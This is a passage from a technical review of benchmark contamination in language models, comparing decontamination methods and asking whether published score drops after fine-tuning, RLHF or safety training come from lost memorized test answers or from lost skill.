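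A contaminated base model is a more basic problem, because the method uses the base model as its clean reference. Zhu, Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it is clean. Replacing a base model's activations with its own changes nothing, so the method can't measure how inflated the base model's score is. Copying those activations into the fine-tuned model might bring memorized answers back. The researcher would need a clean reference with the same architecture, such as a checkpoint from before the test entered the pretraining data, and few developers publish such checkpoints.

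### Changing the input

An older approach changes the question instead of the model. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, use Min-K% to pick out questions the model seems to have seen, and have GPT-4 rewrite them. For GSM8K, GPT-4 writes a new story with the same numbers and calculations. For MMLU, it replaces words with synonyms but keeps names and numbers. If Min-K% still flags a question, GPT-4 rewrites it again, up to three times in total. Min-K% needs token probabilities, but a researcher who rewrites every question can skip the detection step and needs only the model's output.

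To test the method, they trained LLaMA2-7B on half of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Seen questions | Seen, flagged ones rewritten | Seen, all rewritten | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| MMLU (sample) | 87.5 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 53.6 |

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues report that rewriting the flagged questions reduced inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU, but these are reductions in the whole score. If accuracy on the unseen questions reflects the model's skill, the method removed 43% of the inflation on GSM8K and 49% on MMLU. Rewriting had little effect on the original base model, which gained 0.7 points on the GSM8K questions and lost 1.7 on the MMLU ones. The main weakness, as with other paraphrases, is that the model may still recognize the question and recall its answer.

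Chai and colleagues leave the words alone and change the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts the tokens it reads. A small network looks at the embeddings $e(x)$ of a question and adds a slight change $\delta(x)$, so that the model receives

$$e(x) + \delta(x), \qquad |\delta(x)| \le 0.001 \text{ in every component}$$

This network is trained on 400 questions from the same benchmark, with rewards for changes that make the contaminated model's output resemble a reference model's. The researcher therefore needs the contaminated model's parameters and a less contaminated reference model, usually the base model.

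They compared the methods on models that had trained three times on some of the test questions. These results show LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Points lost on clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 92.1 | 0 |
| Rewriting the questions | 94.3 | 88.6 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Replacing shortcut neurons | 81.8 | 69.0 | 5.7 to 19.0 |
| Changing the embeddings | 53.6 | 74.1 | 3.1 to 4.1 |
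| Clean twin, for comparison | 47.4 | 57.6 | |

Changing the embeddings looks like the best compromise, but it may remove new skill as well as recall. The network learns to make the model imitate the reference on that benchmark, and a good imitation would lose both. On TruthfulQA questions that the contaminated LLaMA-3 had never seen, the method cut accuracy from 92.8% to 55.3%. Chai and colleagues count this as successful decontamination, because training on the other questions had raised the score far above the clean twin's 45.2%. But the model can't have memorized questions it never saw, so the method removed more than recall of test answers. The paper's clean tests come from a different benchmark, so they wouldn't detect this.

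Chai and colleagues found that results stayed largely stable when up to 30% of the test had leaked into the reference model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the case where the reference model is the base model itself and has memorized the items in question.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest intervention needs no access to the parameters. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the sampling temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

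$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Near zero, the model always takes the likeliest token. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the sampling temperature in their small models trained on copies of the MATH test. Scores were stable up to about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores in models trained on 10 copies or fewer, and cut them by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models. With 1,000 copies, the score fell to the level of uncontaminated models.

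Long memorized solutions break because each token adds a small risk of error, and a higher temperature increases that risk. Suppose that at temperature 1 each correct token has a probability of 99% and a single rival has the other 1%. The chance of reciting 400 tokens correctly is then only 2%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds for each token, from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and raises that chance to 96%. Measured accuracy also fell more on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, going from temperature 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400.

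In reality, a memorized solution gets easier to continue as the model gets further into it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token $t$ as $E + At^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that never goes away and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reciting all $T$ tokens:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha} - 1\right)\right)$$

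If $E$ is above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If $E$ is about zero, the result depends on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Temperature changes the exponent to roughly $\alpha/\tau$, because it raises the odds at each token to the power $1/\tau$. A model with $\alpha = 0.8$ will eventually depart from the memorized text at temperature 1, but at 0.5 the exponent is about 1.6 and the chance levels off.

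Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" that separates memorization from real ability. Their models had almost no real ability, however, so the twofold drop at low contamination is between two tiny scores and doesn't show how a skilled model would do. A model that can solve a problem might recover from an odd token by taking another route, but a bad token can also ruin reasoning that doesn't rely on memorization.

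Other evidence suggests that models can still recall shorter memorized content when sampled at temperature 1. In *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only lowered the average AUROC of an output-based contamination test from 81.1% to 77.1% across six models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the same increase changed complete recall by less than half a point in four much larger models, on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects. A score that barely drops at temperature 1 is therefore weak evidence of skill, particularly on tests with short answers.

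The test is also unfair when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, unless the researcher adjusts for how concentrated their outputs are. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to pick numbers and found that instruction tuning reduced the entropy (the spread) of the answers in every pair of models it measured. If fine-tuning only doubled the gaps between token scores, the fine-tuned model at temperature 1 would behave exactly like the base model at temperature 0.5. In the example above, the base model would then recite the 400-token solution 2% of the time and the fine-tuned model 96% of the time, although both have memorized it equally well.

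*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) deals with this by matching entropy, running a model trained by reinforcement learning at temperature 0.9 and its base model at 0.6. A researcher studying a benchmark drop could also match entropy, and could run a matched variant of the test, with solutions of similar length, at the same settings. If sampling lowers scores more on the original test than on the variant, memorized solutions are a likely reason. If it lowers both equally, the model may just be writing less coherently.

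### Editing the parameters by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove memorization by editing the model's parameters, without a clean reference model or a list of what to forget. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, curvature is very high in some directions. But these directions differ between passages, so each looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text stay curved in the average. Removing the flat directions should therefore damage recitation more than general ability.

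The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through OLMo-2-7B. For each parameter matrix $W$ they wanted to edit, they recorded the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ (how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output). The averages of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ each have a set of principal directions, $v_j$ and $u_i$, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix can be written as a sum over pairs of these directions:

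$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The curvature of each pair is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. In three of the model's later layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the most curved pairs, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They used some known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

| Material | Share of original performance kept | Example, before and after |
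|---|---|---|
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from pretraining: 99.9% to 3.4% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article supplied: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |

The edit also worked on passages that nobody had singled out. After a rival method trained the model to forget particular passages, it could still recite 60% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. This matters for benchmarks because researchers rarely know everything a model has memorized. But Merullo and colleagues measured recited text and didn't test a model with a known amount of benchmark inflation, so it is unknown how well the edit would correct an inflated score. They also warn that the removed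 memories may resurface with further training.

### When memory is part of the skill

The edited model's errors suggest that its 23-point drop on GSM8K came at least partly from weaker arithmetic, not just from the loss of memorized test items. In one problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. It also did much worse on simple sums generated by a program. On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a larger proportional loss than on the main mathematics tests. In MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics questions but barely changed on computer science questions (26.1% to 26.3%).

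One explanation is that the model had memorized arithmetic facts, as people memorize multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues also consider that exact calculation may need specialized machinery that the model rarely uses for other text. The edit would remove either one, since it removes whatever is rarely used. The study is therefore good evidence that arithmetic and recitation are fragile in the same way, but weaker evidence that arithmetic is a form of recall. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the lower layers were most involved in memorization across the Pythia models. The curvature edit worked in later layers, which is a reason to doubt that memorization happens in one place.

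Factual questions depend on memory because nobody can work out who runs a company from first principles. The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. Accuracy fell little on questions that came with a source text, so the model had lost facts but could still read a text and answer questions about it.

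"Lost memorization" can therefore mean two things. Losing the stored answer to one benchmark question doesn't affect users, but losing the sum of 80 and 160, or the capital of a country, will cause errors far beyond the benchmark. In the formula $S = K + M - E$, memory of sums and capitals belongs in $K$, because it also helps with new questions. If fine-tuning damages the recall of sums, the score also falls on a mathematics variant with changed numbers, so the researcher correctly counts the loss as lost skill. This is harder to check with knowledge tests, because a new question about a different fact can't show whether the model still knows the old one.

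### Telling a lost test item from a lost fact

For a knowledge test, the researcher can test both checkpoints on the same fact, using several new wordings and at least one task that requires the fact. If the fine-tuned model fails only on the test's own wording, it has lost just the memorized test item. If it also fails on all the new wordings and the task, and the base model didn't, it has lost the fact. Applying this rule requires results for each fact, whereas Reddy and Karmakar mainly compared averages.

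In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction. For them, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context like the original source, and knows the fact only if it can answer all of several questions about it, including reversed ones. They ask each question eight times and require more than half of the gradable answers to be right.

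In this invented example, a public test asks when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494). The table shows how many of eight attempts were right for a base model and for two versions of it with different fine-tuning.

| Question | Base | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own wording | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "Give the year of the Spanish-Portuguese agreement at Tordesillas." | 7 | 7 | 0 |
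| "Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world at Tordesillas. When?" | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| "A map dates from 1490. How many years older is it than the Treaty of Tordesillas?" | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| "A map dates from 1490 and a treaty from 1494. How many years older is the map?" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both versions lose the same point on the benchmark. Version A can still produce the date and use it, so it has lost only the test item, while Version B has lost the fact itself. The last question supplies the date as a control. Version B answers it correctly, so trouble with subtraction doesn't explain its failure on the previous question.

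The base model's column is needed to tell whether fine-tuning removed usable knowledge or only a memorized answer. Suppose the base model had answered the test's wording correctly eight times but failed on both new wordings and on the map question without the date. It would have memorized the test answer without having any usable knowledge of the treaty. If fine-tuning then removed that answer, the fine-tuned model's results would match version B's, even though it had lost only the memorized answer.

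Version A's pattern may arise because a model can know a date well enough to answer one clear question about it but not another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) located small sets of parameters that a model needed for one fact in one question format. Switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89% in a representative experiment, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. In 47.9% of the cases they tested during the training of OLMo-3-7B, a fact that the model could already retrieve in one format did not become retrievable in another on schedule.

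A model can therefore lose the ability to use a fact in multiple-choice questions but still use it in open-ended ones. The reworded questions should include the test's own format as well as others. If the model fails every multiple-choice version and answers every open-ended one correctly, it has lost more than a single test item but has not lost the fact entirely, and the researcher should report which types of question it can still answer.

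A model that fails on every wording of a question may still hold the fact in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts in their test but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models they tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts. The researcher should therefore repeat the questions and let the model reason before it answers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses a specially written prompt to recover original facts after an edit to the parameters had replaced them with false ones.

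Fine-tuning can hide facts in a similar way. When OLMo 2 1B had learned 34% of a set of new facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones without the edit that Palit and colleagues used to restore hidden facts, and 88% with it. Users are still worse off if the model can't recall a fact when asked ordinary questions, but the developer may be able to restore the fact without training the model on it again.

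## Published drops reread

Showing that a published drop came from lost memorization requires evidence that the base model had memorized the test, scores for both checkpoints on a matched variant, and a check on refusals, answer format and length of reasoning. No study of a released model discussed here has all three. The clean demonstrations come from small models that researchers contaminated on purpose, such as those in Yang et al. and Schaeffer et al.

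A case with all of that evidence would get the grade "shown," but the released models get one of two lower grades. A case is "consistent with lost memorization" if the base model had memorized part of the test and the fine-tuned model recalled less of it, and "undetermined" if nobody has measured recall in both checkpoints.

### Qwen2.5 on MATH-500

The best evidence about recall in released models comes from giving them incomplete problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem in MATH-500 and counted how often the continuation contained the right answer and how often it completed the problem word for word. Given the first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems released after both models, neither model completed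 any exactly.

These are the percentages of right answers on MATH-500.

| Model | Whole problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 53.8 | 31.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with chat template | 50.6 | 29.2 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with chat template | 82.2 | 43.8 | 24.4 | 13.2 |
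| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |

Without the template, instruction tuning raised the score on whole problems by 11.4 points, but the score when the model saw only the first 40% of each problem fell by 25.2 points. The same thing happened on 83 problems from the AMC contest, where the full score rose from 53.0% to 57.8% and the score from the first 40% fell from 43.4% to 4.8%. The full scores alone give no reason to suspect that the model now recalled less. If it did lose memorized answers, its skill may have improved by more than 11.4 points.

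But the instruction-tuned model may still retain the memorized text. When Wu and colleagues added a chat template to the base model's prompts, its score when given the first 40% of each test item fell from 41.2% to 10.0%. Its parameters hadn't changed, so the memorized text was still there. With the template, the instruction-tuned model scored slightly higher than the base model. Instruction tuning may only have taught the model to answer a fragment as a question instead of continuing it.

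The 41.2% doesn't measure inflation either, because the base model could have recalled a problem and then solved it. Given the first 40% of each problem's text, it completed 39.2% of the problems exactly.

### Random rewards and generated arithmetic

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with GRPO, giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was right. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little from random rewards or got worse.

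Much of Qwen's gain came from better elicitation. The base model scored 72.2% without the chat template but only 50.6% with it, and training mostly made up that difference.

To test whether memorization explained the rest, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

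They attribute the difference to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the rule sets limits 20% below and above that, at 0.68 and 1.02. With random rewards, training on average pushes the probability up if it falls below the lower limit and down if it rises above the upper one. But a probability can't exceed 1, so this token is only pushed up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability seldom reaches either. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already confident about, which on MATH-500 would include memorized answers.

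A model can also be confident about a step because it understands the problem, so this mechanism doesn't distinguish recall from skill. The arithmetic problems are also a poor match for MATH-500. Their answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, and the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. Their results make that likely, but the two tests differ in too many ways to rule out other explanations.

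### Qwen3 on old and newer tests

The appendix to the same study may contain the closest published case to a full diagnosis of a drop. Wu and colleagues also tested three Qwen3 base models and their post-trained versions, which Qwen's developers had fine-tuned for general use. The last column combines LiveMathBench with the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest. None of these runs used a chat template.

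| Model | MATH-500 problems completed from the first 60% | MATH-500 score | Right answers on 130 newer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 21.8% | 68.0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 5.2% | 58.4% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 32.0% | 70.8% | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 5.8% | 62.6% | 14 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 43.6% | 74.0% | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 7.4% | 74.0% | 17 |

In the two smaller models, the MATH-500 score fell by 9.6 and 8.2 points, exact completion fell almost to Llama's level, and results on newer problems didn't get worse. We would expect this pattern if the models lost memorized answers but kept their skill.

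There are several reasons to be careful. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3's post-trained models often reason for longer than that, so some of the lost points may come from unfinished answers. Running these models without the template they were trained on may also have lowered their scores. The newer problems are far harder than MATH-500, and two more right answers out of 130 could easily be chance. The 2025 AIME took place before Qwen3 came out, so the fine-tuning data could have included its problems.

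The AMC results are harder to reconcile with lost memorization. The 4B and 8B base models had memorized even more of that test, completing 33.7% and 41.0% of its problems when given the first 60% of each, and the post-trained models completed none. Yet AMC scores rose after post-training, from 38.6% to 48.2% for the 4B model and from 42.2% to 49.4% for the 8B model. If lost recall lowered MATH-500 scores by 8 to 10 points, it should have hurt AMC scores too, unless gains in skill on these harder problems outweighed it. Running both checkpoints with a much higher token limit, on MATH-500 and on a version with changed numbers, would do much to settle the question.

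### A large gain on an old test

Other comparisons of old and new tests show how easily the effects of answer format can be mistaken for memorization. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of multilingual models, reports one model's scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and again after reinforcement learning.

| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8 | 84.0 |
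| GSM8K | 85.8 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 72.1 | 74.6 |

After reinforcement learning, the score rose 35 points on MATH-500, the old public test, and about 2 on the recent AIME contests. The grader was probably rejecting many right answers on MATH-500 before the training. AIME problems are much harder than most of MATH-500, so a model that solves 72% of them can surely solve more than half of MATH-500. Without that comparison, the gains could suggest that reinforcement learning had brought back memorized answers. If the training had happened in the opposite order, the same scores would have looked like a severe loss of mathematical ability.

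*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on MATH-500 and on Math-Perturb Hard, a set of altered problems. The instruction-tuned models scored noticeably lower on the altered problems than on MATH-500, and the paper cites this drop as support for concerns about memorization. But the altered problems are meant to be harder, so any model should do worse on them. Detecting lost or recovered memorization would require comparing how much instruction tuning changed the score on each test. The paper makes no causal claims about instruction tuning.

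### Qwen2-7B on MATH

*Synthesis by Design* reports that Qwen2-7B's MATH score fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning, and cites flips as evidence of forgetting. Neither the flips nor the other results can show whether the model lost skill or lost memorized answers. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on six collections of mathematics problems, with about 39,000 examples from each. The MATH score fell every time, to between 23.9% and 40.8%, while the GSM8K score rose with three of the collections. With the researchers' own data, GSM8K rose from 67.6% to 78.0%, so the model had not become worse at mathematics in general. It might have lost harder skills, its memory of MATH solutions, or the habit of writing long solutions.

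The researchers favour a version of the first explanation. They suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the model's ability to retrieve background knowledge, and show one problem on which the original model used more of this knowledge and wrote a longer answer. A single example can't establish this, and a model that had stopped reciting memorized solutions would also write shorter answers.

A matched variant would show whether the drop came from lost skill or lost memorization, and the researchers already had most of what they needed to make one. They had translated about 3,900 MATH test problems into short programs that compute the answers. Changing the numbers in a program and running it again gives the answer to a new problem. They mainly used the programs to create harder problems with more steps, but changing only the numbers would have kept the difficulty about the same.

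Some problems stop making sense with different numbers, so the variant might have only 1,500 usable items. On the original test, 9.1% of items went from right to wrong and about 2.6% from wrong to right, which gives the drop a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the variant's items changed about as often, its drop would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing the two drops could then reliably detect about 2.8 points of lost memorization, which is precise enough to show whether memorization explains most of a 6.5-point drop.

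The researchers could also have given Qwen-2-7B the first part of each problem to see whether it could complete the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with later Qwen models. Without such a test, nobody knows how much of MATH this model had memorized.

### InstructGPT and GPT-4

InstructGPT's benchmark drops made the alignment tax well known, and two of them were on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Leaked test items may inflate scores on both. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two runs of the same late stage of the open model's pretraining, one with benchmark items in the data and one without. Removing those items lowered DROP and SQuAD scores substantially. But the filter also removed over 60,000 DROP training examples, so the model may have lost useful training as well as memorized answers.

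The same experiment shows that a leak doesn't prove a score is inflated. The training data had contained all of GSM8K, yet the model did better on GSM8K when it trained without the leaked items. Developers of another model, Marin, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked questions being formatted differently from the test. So even proof that GPT-3 had trained on SQuAD and DROP wouldn't show that InstructGPT's drops came from lost memorization.

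The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also checked for contamination, compared the base model with the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a set of multiple-choice exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not significantly affected the model's capability. Scores fell on some exams, such as SAT Math (from 91.4% to 86.2%), and rose on others, such as the law school admission test (from 67.0% to 72.0%).

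The SAT had 58 mathematics questions at the time, so the drop was three questions. Even if only three answers changed, all for the worse, a model whose ability had not changed would have all three changes go the same way a quarter of the time. OpenAI also extracted answers differently across exams. For some, including certain SAT Math runs, GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then chose a letter in a separate step, while for most exams OpenAI took the letter from the explanation. OpenAI believes that this had little effect, but even a small effect could change three answers.

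OpenAI searched the training data for the exam questions and found that contamination had little effect on most exam results. But according to Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, the contaminated questions may have been the hardest ones. If so, removing them could raise the score even if memorization had inflated it. In any case, the comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF used whole exams. Comparing the two versions separately on contaminated and clean questions would be more informative, because losing recall of memorized answers should lower the score mainly on the contaminated ones.

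The steady average is better evidence than any single exam because it covers many more questions. OpenAI also gave both versions solved examples in the prompt, which made the base model less likely to lose points for the format of its answers. Even so, the model could have lost memorized answers without the average changing if RLHF also helped it show more of its skill.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

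*Safety Tax* reports the largest drops in this group. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which has short fixed thoughts, or SafeChain, which has long reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 |
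| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 |

Huang and colleagues report no contamination check in their methods or results. Memorization is possible, because s1.1-32B comes from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wu and colleagues found that smaller Qwen2.5 models had memorized parts of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

However, lost memorization is unlikely to explain most of the drop after DirectRefusal. The average fell by 30.9 points, 22.6 of which reasoning training had added. Qwen-32B-Instruct presumably had the same memorized answers from pretraining and still scored much lower than the reasoning-trained model. Reasoning training could have revived some of those answers, as fine-tuning did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, but the gaps they found were only about 2 to 4 points.

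Shortened reasoning explains the pattern better. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal trained the model to reason briefly, and its scores fell below where they were before reasoning training. Fine-tuning on SafeChain kept the long reasoning and lowered scores far less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal but only 1.0 after SafeChain. Because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues suspect that training on text that looks familiar to the model does less harm.

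Refusals may have contributed too. For refusals to explain the whole drop, the model would have had to refuse about 40% of the GPQA questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, 47% of those in MATH-500 and 67% of those in AIME. A safety-trained model would be unlikely to refuse contest mathematics more often than questions about chemistry and biology, so refusals probably aren't the main cause. Reading a few dozen answers would show how often the model refused and how long it reasoned. If its reasoning had become shorter, making it reason for longer would show how much of the score could be recovered.

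The drops after SafeChain are harder to interpret. On AIME the score fell from 12 problems to 9, which could be chance. The 7-point drop on GPQA is 14 questions out of 198. MATH-500 fell by 4.2 points, and a loss of that size could well include some lost recall, since related models had memorized the test. The results don't show whether the model lost reasoning ability or stopped using it.

### Alignment training without a measured loss

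*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found no loss of capability from alignment training. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They trained a control model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation, and compared the two models at the end of training.

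| Test | Control | With alignment data | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT (contest mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

The model with alignment data did at least as well on every test, though the instruction-following result is still consistent with a loss of up to 3.5 points. It is unclear why conversations about honesty would raise the software engineering score by 7 points. Part of that difference may be chance variation between training runs, which the intervals probably don't cover.

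The study compares two models only after training, so the table would look the same if reinforcement learning had lowered both models' scores by 5 points. It does show that adding the alignment data caused no further measurable loss, which is more useful to know for a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway.

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report a contamination check. Both models started with the same memorized answers, so contamination matters less here than in a comparison of unrelated models. It could still matter if one training mixture preserved or revived more of those answers than the other. Refusals probably had little effect on the capability tests. In everyday conversations they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and a similar rise on the tests could lower scores by about one point at most.

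These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who trained a model only on safety examples. They are good evidence that alignment training need not reduce benchmark scores when it is a small part of a broader mixture, but they can't explain why s1.1-32B's scores fell.

### What one more test would have added to InstructReplay

Researchers still measure forgetting on tests that have been public for years. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, November 2026) used MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval+, the instruction-following test IFEval, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. The newest of the five dates from 2023. Some recent base models have memorized large parts of such tests, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found with ERNIE.

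Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers about either engineering or biomedicine. The results are averages over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Test | Change in points | Median words per answer before | Median words per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
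| BBH | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | | |

For MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The other tests required written answers, and scores fell as the answers got shorter. On BBH, the share of answers that the parser couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%. That increase alone would lower a score of 70% to about 41%, if the readable answers stayed just as accurate.

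Shi and colleagues conclude, on strong evidence, that fine-tuning mainly damaged how the models write answers. Lost memorization probably played only a small part, at least in Qwen3-4B, one of the three models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B completed only 5.2% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, so it had little visible recall left to lose. But MMLU's steady score isn't good evidence against lost memorization, because a model can still remember answer options after it has forgotten solutions.

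A version of MATH-500 with changed numbers would be most useful for judging the remedy, InstructReplay. This method has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions, a fifth of them on mathematics, then trains the model to stay close to those answers while it learns the new facts. It cut the average decline over the five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4. On MATH-500, the models lost 0.2 points, compared with 4.3 when they were trained on the instruction dataset's own answers instead.

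Part of that 4.1-point advantage could come from memorized solutions that InstructReplay preserved and the other method overwrote. If the advantage were just as large on the same problems with different numbers, readers would know that InstructReplay had better preserved the ability to solve new problems. If it disappeared, the two methods would be about equally good at preserving that ability.

### Grades

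| Case | Grade | Main rival explanation | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 (recall fell, score rose) | Consistent with lost memorization | The tuned model no longer continues fragments | Several prompts that invite both versions to continue the text |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B, MATH-500 | Consistent with lost memorization | Unfinished answers | A higher token limit and changed numbers |
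| Qwen2-7B, MATH | Undetermined | Lost skill or shorter solutions | Changed numbers, using the existing programs |
| InstructGPT, SQuAD and DROP | Undetermined | Lost skill or a changed answer style | New questions about unpublished passages |
| GPT-4, SAT Math | Undetermined | Chance | Many more questions, split by contamination |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | Undetermined, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of it | Shortened reasoning | Making the model reason for longer |
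| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | Undetermined | Chance or lost skill | A large matched variant of MATH-500 |
| Models fine-tuned on facts in *InstructReplay* | Undetermined, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of it | Short or unreadable answers | Prompts for full solutions, then changed numbers |
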